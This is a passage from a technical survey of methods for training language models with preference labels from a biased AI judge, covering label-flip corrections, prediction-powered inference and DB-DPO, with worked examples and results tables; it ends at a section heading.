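FA-DPO performed well on simulated label flips. With 40% of labels in the UltraFeedback dataset flipped, Llama-3.1-8B trained with FA-DPO ranked 78.9% of test comparisons correctly, compared with 65.0% for DPO and 66.6% for the best alternative. The FA-DPO model's win rate over the starting model was 68.5%, compared with 56.1% for DPO.

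The simulation suited the method, however, because a logistic model built on the same kinds of features flipped every label whose score passed a threshold. The flips were therefore concentrated in a recognisable part of the data, such as pairs of long answers, and the policy could learn the right preferences from the rest. Without added flips, a small model trained with FA-DPO on UltraFeedback was more accurate than one trained with DPO (73.1% against 68.2%), but its win rate was no higher (66.9% against 67.0%).

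FA-DPO uses no trusted labels. Its features stay the same when the two answers swap places, so the flip model can learn that labels are unreliable when answers differ greatly in length, but it cannot learn that the judge is wrong mainly when it picks the longer answer.

### PLC-DPO: clean, flipped or tied

Posterior label correction DPO (PLC-DPO) adds a third possibility, that neither answer is clearly better. For each comparison, it takes these steps:

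1. Calculate the margin m and standardise it using a running mean and standard deviation, giving z. A very negative z means the policy disagrees with the label far more than usual.
2. Score three states. The "clean" score rises with z, the "flip" score falls with z, and the "tie" score is highest when z is near zero.
3. Convert the scores into three weights, q, that sum to one.
4. Train on q_clean ℓ(m) + q_flip ℓ(−m) + q_tie log(1 + e^|m|), where the last term discourages a large margin in either direction.
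5. Mix this with the ordinary DPO loss, giving the correction more influence when one state clearly dominates. For the first 7% of training, use only ordinary DPO.

Unlike RPO, this method can reverse the direction of training. If the margin is −0.5 and the weights are 0.1 for clean and 0.9 for flip, the push is 0.1 × 0.62 − 0.9 × 0.38, or −0.28. The weights depend on how unusual a margin is within the dataset, so they are not estimates of the flip rate. In one test, the researchers flipped 5% of the labels and the flip state received 27% of the total weight, although some of the original labels were probably wrong too.

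Across the 57 combinations, PLC-DPO beat ordinary DPO 60.5% of the time on average. The next-best method, rDPO, managed 55.5%. The gains varied by dataset:

| Training data | rDPO | ROPO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 45.4% | 59.6% | 60.7% |
| HH-Golden | 78.9% | 39.0% | 74.3% |
| Nectar-60k | 49.2% | 34.6% | 50.6% |
| ORPO-mix-40k | 48.1% | 48.9% | 50.2% |

PLC-DPO was the best or nearly the best on every dataset, but it barely improved on DPO for the last two datasets, which Cho and colleagues describe as comparatively clean. When they flipped 30% of the labels in those two, PLC-DPO's win rates with Qwen2.5-7B rose to 72.3% and 69.5%. ROPO came close, at 69.3% and 68.7%. A reward model judged the responses in these experiments. In a smaller check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged responses to 200 AlpacaEval 2 prompts, and PLC-DPO and ROPO almost tied, at 56.75% and 56.5%.

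Much of the benefit seems to come from reversing labels. On four evaluation sets, a small model averaged 59.0% with the full method, 51.6% without the flip state and 53.4% when the method only down-weighted doubtful labels. The researchers chose the sets that showed the clearest differences, so the typical effect may be smaller.

PLC-DPO also uses no trusted labels. With 20% of labels flipped at random, a flipped comparison received a higher flip weight than an unflipped one about 73% of the time. The weights are therefore useful, but far from reliable for any single label.

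### Learning weights from a small clean set

Meta-reweighting uses trusted comparisons to learn which of the others deserve weight. Qu and colleagues tested a version called MWN-DPO, named after an earlier method, Meta-Weight-Net. A small neural network takes the DPO scores of the two answers and returns a weight between 0 and 1. Training repeats four steps:

1. Weight a batch of noisy comparisons and make a trial update to the policy.
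2. Measure the trial policy's loss on the clean comparisons.
3. Adjust the network to raise the weights of comparisons whose updates reduce that loss and lower the weights of those that increase it.
4. Recalculate the weights and make the real update.

In principle, weights can correct even a preference that points the wrong way. If the judge favours answer A with probability q, and labels for A and B have weights g_A and g_B, DPO learns a score gap of

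log[q/(1 − q)] + log(g_A/g_B).

In the earlier example of a judge that favours length, 90% of people prefer the shorter answer A, but only 36% of the judge's labels are for A. To restore the 90% preference, which is odds of 9 to 1, labels for A would need 16 times the weight of labels for B, because (0.36 × 16)/0.64 = 9. Qu and colleagues prove that ideal weights recover the clean optimum, assuming that the network can represent any weighting. A real network whose only inputs are the two DPO scores may be unable to identify which labels need the extra weight.

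The clean set had 256 comparisons for summaries (TL;DR) and 512 for dialogue (HH-RLHF). To label it, the researchers took the original human labels, before adding any flips, and reversed those that three language models all marked as wrong. Nobody checked the resulting labels by hand for this experiment.

They also developed PACMR-DPO, which needs no clean set. It translates each prompt into Chinese and back into English, and trains the weighting network to keep the policy's preference between the two answers the same. It does this only when the policy is at least 60% confident in its preference. The table shows wins minus losses against ordinary DPO, as a percentage of 800 prompts. The "simple weight" is σ(m), with no weighting network.

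| Method | TL;DR, 20% flipped | 30% | 40% | HH-RLHF, 20% flipped | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 33 | 41 | 41 | 25 | 33 | 22 |
| Simple weight | 44 | 53 | 37 | 45 | 49 | 20 |
| MWN-DPO | 41 | 52 | 53 | 41 | 59 | 23 |
| PACMR-DPO | 48 | 53 | 50 | 45 | 61 | 24 |

PACMR-DPO did about as well as MWN-DPO, and the simple weight achieved most of the gain. Each figure has a margin of error of roughly 5 points from the choice of prompts alone, so the small differences mean little. The network separated flipped from unflipped comparisons less well as flips became more common. For PACMR-DPO on TL;DR, the average weights of unflipped and flipped comparisons were 0.72 and 0.33 at a 20% flip rate, but 0.56 and 0.41 at 40%. On HH-RLHF at 40%, the two averages were almost equal.

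Trusted labels may still be needed to correct a real judge, because all the flips in these results were random. Most labels were therefore still correct, and the policy could learn to recognise the exceptions. A policy that has learned from a judge to favour long answers will usually still favour them after the prompt is translated, so a consistency check would miss a bias that a clean set could reveal.

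### Dropping labels or flipping them

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways to clean preference data before training. Some used GPT-4o as a single judge to find doubtful labels, and others used a committee of six public reward models. Yeh and Li then either dropped the doubtful comparisons or flipped their labels, trained Llama-3-8B with DPO, and scored its answers with a separate reward model. Scores are comparable only within a column.

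| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| One judge, drop | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| One judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Majority of six, drop | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| All six, drop | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |

Dropping the comparisons that a majority of the committee rejected gave the highest score of any method on all four datasets. Across the five detection methods tested with both dropping and flipping, dropping did better in 16 of 20 cases. Gao and colleagues also found that filtering was the most effective remedy in their experiments with simulated noise.

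Yeh and Li explain the result partly by the kinds of comparisons the committee rejected. They read 50 of these from HelpSteer2 and found that many had vague or incomplete prompts. Both answers to such a prompt may be poor, in which case flipping the label does not help. Other rejected labels were correct, so flipping them created new errors.

In Yeh and Li's benchmark, dropping only the PKU-SafeRLHF comparisons that all six models rejected cut the score from 6.32 to 3.27, while dropping the larger group that a majority rejected raised it to 8.48. Such a large reversal suggests that scores may vary considerably between training runs, which is a reason to treat the results with caution. The datasets also had no verified labels, so Yeh and Li could not measure how many of the rejected labels were wrong.

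Whether reversing labels is worthwhile depends on how accurately the developer can identify the wrong ones. In the example at the start of this section, the label had a 31% chance of being correct. If the developer reversed many such labels, about 31% of the reversed labels would be wrong. By the (1 − 2ε)² rule from the previous section, each would be worth about 0.15 of a clean label, so dropping them instead would lose little. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, people agreed with 92% of the reversals they checked. At that accuracy, a reversed label is worth about 0.71 of a clean one. This may explain why reversing labels helped there but usually hurt in Yeh and Li's benchmark.

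### When a model confirms its own bias

A model trained on biased labels can treat the bias as evidence that those labels are correct. Suppose the policy has learned from the length-biased judge that A, the shorter answer, wins 36% of the time. Applying Bayes' rule with ε = 0.2 gives the following:

| Judge's label | Estimated chance that it is correct | True chance |
|---|---|---|
| A, the shorter answer | 69% | 100% |
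| B, the longer answer | 88% | 16% |

When people prefer the longer answer, B, this judge always agrees, so its labels for A are always right. It labels B the winner 64% of the time, but people choose B in only 10% of comparisons, so about 16% (10/64) of its labels for B are right. The correction therefore treats the less reliable labels, those for B, as the more reliable ones. If training continues with the softened labels, the preference for A falls from 36% to 27%, the same wrong result that rDPO gave.

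As with the length-adjusted Bradley–Terry model earlier, the judge's labels alone cannot distinguish true preferences from judge errors. Under FA-DPO, the observed 36% could reflect a true 36% preference for A with no judge errors, or a true 90% preference for A with 67.5% of the labels flipped.

The theoretical guarantees do not cover this case because they assume accurate predictions of people's preferences, which a developer with a biased judge does not have. Cao and colleagues prove that RPO finds the true reliability if the policy already predicts people's preferences perfectly. Xu and colleagues make a similar assumption when they prove that FA-DPO's flip model converges.

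Cho and colleagues looked for signs of self-confirmation in PLC-DPO. Its flip weights predicted disagreements between the dataset's labels and a separate reward model fairly well, and a longer warm-up hardly changed its ability to find injected flips. These checks are reassuring about random errors, but they would not detect a bias that the policy and the reward model share. Cho and colleagues also warn that the margin may be misleading when the policy and its reference model make the same systematic errors.

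### Breaking the circle with human-checked comparisons

Human labels provide evidence about the judge that does not depend on the policy. The developer can use them to fit the flip model directly, with a separate flip rate for each direction of error. In the length example, the developer would estimate from 1,000 human-checked comparisons that the judge's flip rate is 60% (with a margin of error of about 5 points) when people prefer the shorter answer and close to zero when they prefer the longer one.

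These two rates fit into the bounded loss. When the judge picks the longer answer, the loss becomes

−log[σ(m) + 0.6σ(−m)],

because the label could be a correct report or an overturned human choice. When the judge picks the shorter answer, the ordinary loss applies. If people prefer A with probability p, the judge should now pick A with probability 0.4p. The observed 36% gives p = 90%, which is correct.

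The judge's flip rates given the human choice are more stable than the share of each kind of label that is correct, and Bayes' rule can combine them with what the policy learns about each pair. In the human-checked set, about 77% of the judge's labels for longer answers would be correct, but softening all of them by that amount would raise the learned preference for A only from 36% to 51%. The 77% is far too high for this pair because it averages over pairs where the longer answer is better and pairs where it is worse.

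A real judge's flip rate may also depend on topic, answer order and the size of the length difference. A logistic regression can include several of these features. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten flips for each coefficient, so 200 flips would support about 20 coefficients, and 300 human-checked comparisons with 66 flips would support about six. None of the four methods above fits its flip model to human-checked comparisons in this way, so the benefit with a real judge remains untested here.

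Human-checked comparisons can also test a correction that was learned without them. Suppose a method would reverse 150 of the judge's labels in the human-checked set, and people agree with 90 of those reversals. That is 60%, with a margin of error of 8 points, so dropping the labels would be safer than reversing them. People should also check the labels that the method keeps. In the length example, most of the damage comes from wrong labels for B that the method rates 88% likely to be correct, and checking only the reversals would miss them.

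## Subtracting the measured gap between judge and human labels

The corrections in the previous two sections need a description of how the judge errs, such as a single flip rate or a formula that predicts flips from features. A developer can instead use the human-checked set to measure the overall effect of the errors, then subtract it. This approach, called prediction-powered inference, works for a single number, such as a win rate, and for a training loss.

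### Correcting a win rate without an error model

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people would prefer a new policy's answers to an old one's. The judge reports that the new policy wins 70% of the comparisons in the pool. On the human-checked set, the judge reports 68%, but people prefer the new policy only 60% of the time. The judge overstates the win rate by 8 points, so the corrected estimate is 70% − 8%, or 62%. In general,

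corrected win rate = (1/N) Σ_pool ẑ − (1/n) Σ_checked (ẑ − z),

where ẑ is 1 if the judge prefers the new policy and 0 if not, and z is the same for the human label. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended this idea from averages to quantities such as medians and regression coefficients. For averages it is an old method. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the formula is algebraically the same as one that survey statisticians published in 1976.

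The same calculation can start from the human labels: 60% + (70% − 68%) = 62%. The judge's figure is 2 points higher on the pool than on the checked set, which suggests that the checked set happened to contain slightly too many comparisons that the new policy loses. The estimate therefore moves up by 2 points.

The correction doesn't require a model of the judge's errors because it uses only their average effect. If the checked set is a random sample of the pool, the expected gap is the same in both, whether the errors come from length, position, topic or chance. Chen and colleagues show that the corrected win rate is unbiased for any number of comparisons.

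The checked set does have to represent the pool. The judge in the Rogan–Gladen example is right 90% of the time when people prefer the new policy and 70% of the time when they prefer the old one. If the new policy truly wins 50% of the checked comparisons, the judge's labels give it 60%, a gap of 10 points. If it truly wins 60% of the pool, the judge's labels give it 66% there, a gap of only 6 points. Subtracting 10 points from 66% gives 56%, which is 4 points too low. Rogan–Gladen would still give the correct 60%, because the judge's two accuracy rates are the same in both sets.

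The developer must also avoid tuning the judge on the same comparisons used to measure its errors. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) calls this double-dipping and reports that it makes confidence intervals too narrow. If a developer rewrites the judge's instructions until it agrees with the human labels on those comparisons, the measured gap will be smaller than the gap in the pool, and the correction will be too weak. The developer can prevent this by tuning the judge on one part of the human labels and measuring the gap on another.

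Subtracting the gap removes the judge's errors but not the annotators'. If annotators err 10% of the time at random, a true win rate of 62.5% appears as 60% in their labels, and the corrected estimate has the same error.

### When the judge's labels add precision

The corrected estimate is unbiased, but it may not be more precise than an estimate from the human labels alone. With a large pool, its variance is about (d − g²)/n, where d is the rate at which the judge and people disagree and g is the average gap. The human-only estimate has variance w(1 − w)/n, where w is the win rate according to people.

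With 1,000 checked comparisons and a 60% win rate, the human labels alone give a margin of error of 3.0 points. With 50,000 judge labels and a gap of 8 points, the corrected estimate's margin is 2.1 points if the judge disagrees with people on 12% of comparisons, 2.9 points at 22%, and 3.5 points at 32%. Above about 24% disagreement, the corrected estimate is less precise than one from the human labels alone. In general, according to Song and colleagues, the judge improves the estimate only if the variance of its labels is less than twice their covariance with the human labels.

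Real judges can fail this test. For example, GPT-4o's 33% disagreement rate on JudgeBench would be too high for the basic correction to help unless the errors were heavily skewed in one direction.

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, propose using the judge only where it is informative. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time on half the comparisons and guesses on the other half, and both policies win equally often. Using all its labels makes the margin of error about 10% wider than with human labels alone. Using its labels only on the half it can judge, coded as +½ and −½, makes the margin about 16% narrower. The estimate stays unbiased as long as the developer applies the same filter to the pool and the checked set. A developer can also reduce the judge's weight on every comparison, as *PPI++* (2023) does, which the next section covers.

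### DB-DPO: the same correction for a training loss

A training loss is also an average over comparisons, so the developer can correct it in the same way. Xia and colleagues call their version debiased direct preference optimization (DB-DPO):

DB-DPO loss = (average judge-label loss on the pool) − (average of [judge-label loss − human-label loss] on the checked set).

Let M be the margin in favour of the answer that people chose. When the judge agrees with people, both labels give a loss of ℓ(M), and the difference is zero. When they disagree, the judge's label gives ℓ(−M) and the human label gives ℓ(M). Because ℓ(−M) = ℓ(M) + M, the difference is exactly M. The loss therefore simplifies to

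DB-DPO loss = (1/N) Σ_pool ℓ(m) − (1/n) Σ_disagreements M,

where m is the margin in favour of the judge's choice. Training fits the judge's labels as usual, but it also gets a bonus for preferring the human choice wherever the judge was wrong. Like rDPO, DB-DPO adds a term linear in the margin. But rDPO rewards a larger margin for the judge's choice on every comparison, whereas DB-DPO rewards the human choice on the checked disagreements.

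For any fixed policy, the judge-label loss has the same expected value on the pool and on a representative checked set. These two terms cancel on average and leave the human-label loss. The judge that favours length illustrates this. People prefer the shorter answer A 90% of the time, but A wins only 36% of the judge's labels. If m is the margin in favour of A, the expected judge-label loss is

0.36ℓ(m) + 0.64ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + 0.64m.

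The judge overturns 60% of the human choices for A, so people choose A and the judge chooses B in 54% of comparisons. The opposite disagreement never occurs. Subtracting 0.54m leaves

ℓ(m) + 0.10m = 0.9ℓ(m) + 0.1ℓ(−m),

which is exactly the loss on human labels. Training now recovers the 90% preference for A, whereas rDPO with the overall flip rate moved it from 36% to 27%. The developer did not need to know that length caused the errors.

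This calculation assumes unlimited human checks of the same pair. In practice, most pairs in the pool have no human label, so the correction affects them only if the policy generalises from the checked disagreements. If it learns from 200 disagreements that people often prefer the shorter answer, it can apply that pattern throughout the pool.

### The risk of memorising disagreements

The policy may instead memorise the 200 disagreements. The bonus for each one grows in proportion to its margin and has no upper limit. Suppose there are 1,000 checked comparisons and 50,000 in the pool. Raising the margins of the 200 disagreements to 10 and changing nothing else lowers the loss by 200 × 10/1,000, or 2. The judge-label loss starts at 0.69 and cannot fall below zero, so memorisation can lower the total loss by more than learning from the whole pool can.

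Each disagreement also produces an unusually large gradient with respect to its margin. The gradient's size stays at 1/1,000 however large the margin becomes, while that of a comparison in the pool is at most 1/50,000 when its margin is positive and shrinks as the margin grows. The 800 agreements don't offset this because their two losses cancel. Adding the checked comparisons to the pool with the judge's labels would hardly help, since each would contribute an opposing gradient of at most 1/51,000.

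Xia and colleagues exclude this problem in their theory by assuming bounded rewards. In their experiments, they made only one training pass through the data, which limits memorisation. The precautions for rDPO, capping margins and stopping early, also apply here. More checked comparisons help too, because each disagreement then has less influence and there are more disagreements to learn a common pattern from.

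A small checked set makes the correction noisy even without memorisation. Frankel and colleagues write the same correction as a training gradient and show that, except in special cases, its variance has a floor proportional to 1/n, however many judge labels the developer adds.

### When the checked answers come from other models

Developers often have human labels for answers written by an older model or by people, while the pool contains answers from the current policy. The judge's average gap may then differ between the two sets. DB-DPO corrects for this by weighting each checked comparison by

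w = [π_pool(y₁ | x)/π_checked(y₁ | x)] × [π_pool(y₂ | x)/π_checked(y₂ | x)],

where π_pool and π_checked are the probabilities that each source produces a given answer. These density-ratio weights give more influence to checked pairs that would be common in the pool.

Suppose the judge flips 35% of comparisons with a large length difference and 10% of the rest. Comparisons with a large difference make up 40% of the pool but only 20% of the checked set, so the overall flip rate is 20% in the pool and 15% in the checked set. Weighting the checked comparisons with a large difference by 40/20 = 2 and the rest by 60/80 = 0.75 gives a flip rate of 0.2 × 2 × 35% + 0.8 × 0.75 × 10% = 20%, which matches the pool.

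The exact probabilities are usually unknown for answers from people or outside models. Xia and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to distinguish the current model's answers from those in the human-labelled dataset. The classifier's log-odds for each answer approximate the log of the ratio, and adding the two answers' log-odds gives the log of the pair's weight. They trained one classifier on each half of the data and used it to score the other half, so no classifier weighted pairs it was trained on.

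They then limited each weight to between 0.8 and 1.25. This prevents a few pairs from dominating the correction, but the weights can then correct only mild differences. The weight of 2 in the example would become 1.25 before rescaling. In their summarisation test, DB-DPO's win rate was 74.6% with estimated weights and 74.0% with every weight set to 1, a difference smaller than the margin of error.

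Density ratios cannot correct for kinds of answers that the checked source never produces. These weights also assume that both sets have the same distribution of prompts. Drawing the checked comparisons from the pool is simpler and safer, because every weight is then 1.

### DIPO: correcting a preference probability

DB-DPO still assumes the Bradley–Terry model, whose scores cannot represent circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Xia and colleagues also introduce debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO), which avoids these scores. It trains the policy to maximise the probability that people prefer its answers to the reference model's, minus the usual penalty for moving away from that model.

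At each training step, DIPO does the following:

1. The policy and the reference model write new answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The judge compares them, which gives a direct but biased estimate of the policy's win rate.
3. The method estimates the judge's bias from the human-checked set and subtracts it.
4. The policy moves in the direction that raises the corrected win rate.

The bias estimate is

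(1/2n) Σ (ẑ − z)(w₁₂ − w₂₁),

where ẑ and z now show whether the judge and people prefer answer y₁ to y₂. The weight w₁₂ is the probability that the policy writes y₁ and the reference model writes y₂, divided by the probability that the original source wrote both. In w₂₁, the policy and the reference model swap answers.

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the two weights are equal and the correction is zero. This is right, because a model should beat itself half the time under any judge. Suppose people chose y₁, the judge chose y₂, and training has moved the weights to 1.2 and 0.9. The bias estimate for this pair is (−1)(0.3)/2, or −0.15. Subtracting it adds 0.15/n to the estimated win rate, which rewards the policy for making the human choice more likely.

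The weights change with the policy, so answers unlike those in the checked set eventually have little support in the human data. People may then need to check new answers. Xia and colleagues also limit the weights to between 0.8 and 1.25. Once a weight reaches a limit, it stops changing and no longer affects the policy's updates. This reduces the risk of memorisation but weakens the correction.

### Doubly robust estimation

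DIPO builds on the estimator in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which also combines a model's predicted preferences with weighted corrections from observed labels. That estimator is doubly robust, meaning it converges to the true preference probability if either the preference model or the estimated reference policy is correct. If both are slightly wrong, the remaining bias depends on the product of their errors, so errors of 0.1 and 0.2 would contribute a bias on the order of 0.02.

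They tested this on film-review completions with a known true win rate of 68.1%. They replaced the preference model with random numbers, the reference policy with a model without fine-tuning, or both. When both were wrong, the estimate hardly improved beyond 800 comparisons, but the error fell substantially when either one was correct.

They also used the estimator for training. On TL;DR summaries, with GPT-4o picking the winners, the resulting policy won 65.0% of comparisons against rDPO's policy and 63.5% against cDPO's. A policy trained with the estimator on dialogue performed about as well as these methods on a general benchmark.

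In DIPO, the judge replaces the preference model. The developer already expects the judge to be biased, so double robustness helps mainly when the weights are accurate. The weights can be exact if the checked answers came from a model whose probabilities the developer can compute.

### What the error bounds depend on

Xia and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far a DB-DPO policy's expected reward can fall short of the best policy trained with the same penalty. The bound has three terms:

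- **Pool size:** This term shrinks as the judge labels more comparisons.
- **Checked-set size and disagreement:** This term shrinks as people check more comparisons or as the judge agrees with them more often. Halving the disagreement rate has the same effect as doubling the checked set.
- **Weight error:** This term grows with the error in the density ratios and with the disagreement rate. It is zero if the ratios are known, including when both sets of answers come from the same source.

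The bound is loose. In the general version, halving either of the sampling terms takes 16 times as much data. Under stronger conditions, which the researchers verify for models that train only a linear reward layer on frozen features, it takes four times as much. The bound also uses the highest disagreement rate for any comparison, not the average, so for the judge that favours length the rate could be 60% instead of 20%. The bound contains unknown constants, so a developer cannot use it to calculate how many comparisons to check.

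DIPO's bound on the lost win rate includes the loss due to the penalty, the sampling errors from the human labels and from each batch of judge labels, and the amount by which training stops short of the optimum. Another term is the judge's error multiplied by the error in the weights, which is zero if the weights are exact, even if the judge is biased. The bound assumes weights without limits, so the limits used in the experiments add further error.

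### Experiments with constructed biases

Xia and colleagues tested both methods on three tasks. They gave each judge a fixed rule that overrode its own preference in some comparisons, so that they knew the source of the bias.

| Task | Source of trusted labels | Constructed bias | Judge's agreement with trusted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Sentiment classifier | Picks the first answer if sentiment scores are close | 63.0% |
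| Summaries | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Picks the longer summary if lengths differ by more than 4.5 words | 63.1% |
| Dialogue | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Picks the answer it finds more probable if the difference is large | 67.1% |

Claude Haiku provided labels in place of people for the summary and dialogue tasks, and the classifier did so for film reviews. The experiments therefore test whether the methods can recover one model's preferences from another's biased labels. By default, 20% of the training comparisons had trusted labels (about 1,000 for film reviews, 2,950 for summaries and 2,500 for dialogue).

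The table shows win rates for film reviews against the starting model, as judged by the classifier. Win rates for the other two tasks are against the datasets' reference or preferred answers. Haiku and GPT-6 Luna, which had no part in training, each judged both of these tasks. DIPO+ is a variant that adds a second estimate of the win rate from the trusted labels alone.

| Training | Film reviews | Summaries, Haiku | Summaries, GPT | Dialogue, Haiku | Dialogue, GPT |
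|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled DPO | 83.1% | 71.8% | 71.9% | 57.0% | 53.8% |
| DB-DPO | 86.8% | 74.6% | 74.1% | 59.7% | 55.4% |
| DPO, all trusted labels | 89.9% | 81.6% | 77.2% | 64.5% | 58.9% |
| Pooled IPO | 70.2% | 65.6% | 67.7% | 58.8% | 54.7% |
| DIPO | 73.5% | 69.8% | 67.0% | 60.6% | 57.1% |
| DIPO+ | 86.8% | 75.8% | 72.2% | 62.7% | 57.6% |
| IPO, all trusted labels | 89.5% | 78.3% | 77.2% | 63.6% | 59.1% |

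DB-DPO beat pooled training in every column, by 1.6 to 3.7 points. It closed 29% to 55% of the gap between pooled training and training entirely on trusted labels. The dialogue gains are the least certain because each dialogue win rate has a margin of error of about 1.9 points.

DIPO beat pooled IPO in four of the five columns but did slightly worse on summaries when GPT picked the winners. DIPO+ did much better than DIPO, but part of the gain may come from letting the policy move further from the reference model rather than from correcting more of the judge's bias. DIPO+ adds a second estimate of the win rate, which doubles the reward for winning but leaves the penalty unchanged, and this has the same effect as halving the penalty.

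The pooled DPO results for summaries in the background section came from a larger test, in which Xia and colleagues varied the share of trusted labels from 5% to 30%:

| Trusted labels | Haiku: pooled DPO | Haiku: DB-DPO | GPT: pooled DPO | GPT: DB-DPO | GPT: pooled IPO | GPT: DIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (about 740) | 67.1% | 69.5% | 69.5% | 69.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |
| 10% (about 1,480) | 67.9% | 73.4% | 70.3% | 72.5% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
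| 20% (about 2,950) | 71.8% | 74.6% | 71.9% | 74.1% | 67.7% | 67.0% |
| 30% (about 4,430) | 72.5% | 76.3% | 72.9% | 74.8% | 68.8% | 63.5% |

With about 1,480 trusted labels, DB-DPO did roughly as well as pooled training with 4,430. With 740, its advantage was 2.4 points according to Haiku and a negligible 0.4 according to GPT. The evidence for correcting a judge with a few hundred labels is therefore weaker than for doing so with a few thousand.

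DIPO's results were erratic. When GPT judged, DIPO lost to pooled IPO at 10%, 20% and 30%, and its win rate fell to 63.5% with the largest share of trusted labels. When Haiku judged, DIPO beat pooled IPO at every share, although by only 0.3 points at 30%. The policy may have learned preferences specific to Haiku, or the 30% training run may have gone badly.

The published intervals cannot be used to decide between these explanations, because they measure uncertainty from the choice of test prompts for a single trained policy and omit variation between training runs. A difference of 2 or 3 points could therefore be partly due to chance in training. Chance is a less likely explanation for DB-DPO's overall gain, since its advantage is consistent across tasks and label shares.

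The comparison also lacks human-only training, here DPO on the trusted labels alone. The judges disagreed with the trusted labels on 33% to 37% of comparisons. At such rates, a win-rate estimate that adds the judge's labels is usually less precise than one based on the trusted labels alone. Policy training is a different problem, and the additional comparisons may still have helped there, but beating pooled training does not show that they did.

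## Choosing how strongly to correct

Subtracting the measured gap removes the judge's bias on average, but the gap has sampling error because it comes from a small human-checked set. Suppose the judge favours shorter answers 2 percentage points less often than people do. With 300 checked comparisons and 10% disagreement, the measured gap has a standard error of 1.8 points, so it could easily come out at 0 or 4. Subtracting either figure would leave an error as large as the original bias. When the true gap is small, subtracting only part of the measured gap can give a better result.

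### One weight: how much to rely on the judge

Training follows the gradient of the loss, which sets the direction and size of each update to the model. A prediction-powered method computes three gradients at each step:

- **g_human** uses a batch of human-checked comparisons with their human labels.
- **g_checked** uses the same comparisons with the judge's labels.
- **g_pool** uses a batch from the judge-labelled pool.

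It combines them as

prediction-powered gradient = g_human + λ(g_pool − g_checked).

If both batches are random samples of the same kind of comparison, the term in brackets averages to zero. Every value of λ therefore gives the correct gradient on average, and λ changes only the noise. Setting λ to 0 gives human-only training, and setting it to 1 gives the full subtraction that DB-DPO uses. *PPI++* introduced the values in between for estimates such as win rates. With a large pool, λ = C/V_j gives the least noise, where V_j is the variance of the judge-label gradient across comparisons and C is its covariance with the human-label gradient.

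These quantities are unknown and change during training. *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces PP-SSL, a method that adjusts λ after every step, moving it in the direction that would have made the last combined gradient shorter. Every λ gives the same average gradient, so combined gradients that are shorter on average are less noisy.

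Tests of PP-SSL used regression and image classification tasks, with a labelling model that did badly on one subgroup. In one test, a network learned to estimate ages from about 700 photographs with trusted labels and 16,500 labelled by the model. When the labelling model had seen few people under 30, pooled training did worse than training on the trusted labels alone, and PP-SSL did better than both. On synthetic data, PP-SSL roughly matched the best fixed λ. None of these tests used preference data.

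### A second weight: how much bias to leave

PP-SSL always gives the human-label gradient a weight of 1. ABC-Align, the method that Frankel and colleagues propose, lets that weight vary too:

ABC gradient = a · g_human + b · g_pool + (1 − a − b) · g_checked.

The three weights sum to 1. Both judge-label gradients have the same average bias, whose size is B, so the combined gradient has a bias of (1 − a)B. The weight a therefore sets how much bias remains, and b sets how much the method uses the pool. Other methods correspond to particular choices:

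| Method | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Human-only training | 1 | 0 |
| Judge labels only | 0 | 1 |
| Pooled training | n/(n + N) | N/(n + N) |
| Full subtraction | 1 | 1 |
| PP-SSL | 1 | λ |

The best choice minimises the expected squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. Let V_h be the variance of the human-label gradient between comparisons. With an unlimited pool, the expected squared error is

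(1 − a)²B² + [(1 − a − b)²V_j + a²V_h + 2a(1 − a − b)C]/n.

For any a, the best b is (1 − a) + aC/V_j. Substituting this leaves

(1 − a)²B² + a²S/n, where S = V_h − C²/V_j.

S is the part of the variance in the human-label gradient that the judge's labels cannot explain. If the correlation between the two gradients is ρ, then S = V_h(1 − ρ²). Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives −2(1 − a)B² + 2aS/n = 0, so

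a* = B²/(B² + S/n),

and the smallest possible error is a*S/n. The result is a weighted average of two estimates. One uses only the judge's labels and has a squared error of B². The other is the best unbiased correction, with a squared error of S/n. The more accurate estimate gets more weight.

For example, a reward model might have only one adjustable number, m, the bonus it adds to the shorter answer's score. Each comparison contributes a gradient of σ(m) − y, where y is 1 if the label favours the shorter answer and 0 if not. The average gradient therefore depends on the share of labels that favour the shorter answer, and B is the difference between the judge's share and people's. Suppose people favour the shorter answer 60% of the time and check 300 comparisons. The last five rows show the typical (root-mean-square) error in that share, in percentage points.

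| | Accurate judge | Biased judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's share for the shorter answer | 58% | 40% |
| Disagreement with people | 10% | 30% |
| B | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| S | 0.089 | 0.190 |
| Best a | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Best b | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Error, human labels only | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Error, judge labels only | 2.0 | 20.0 |
| Error, full subtraction | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Error, best λ | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Error, best a and b | 1.3 | 2.5 |

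With the accurate judge, leaving 42% of the bias in place reduces the error from 1.7 points to 1.3. With the biased judge, the best value of a is so close to 1 that the second weight makes no visible difference. Full subtraction is slightly worse than ignoring the biased judge, as it was for win rates when disagreement was high.

### The floor that more judge labels cannot lower

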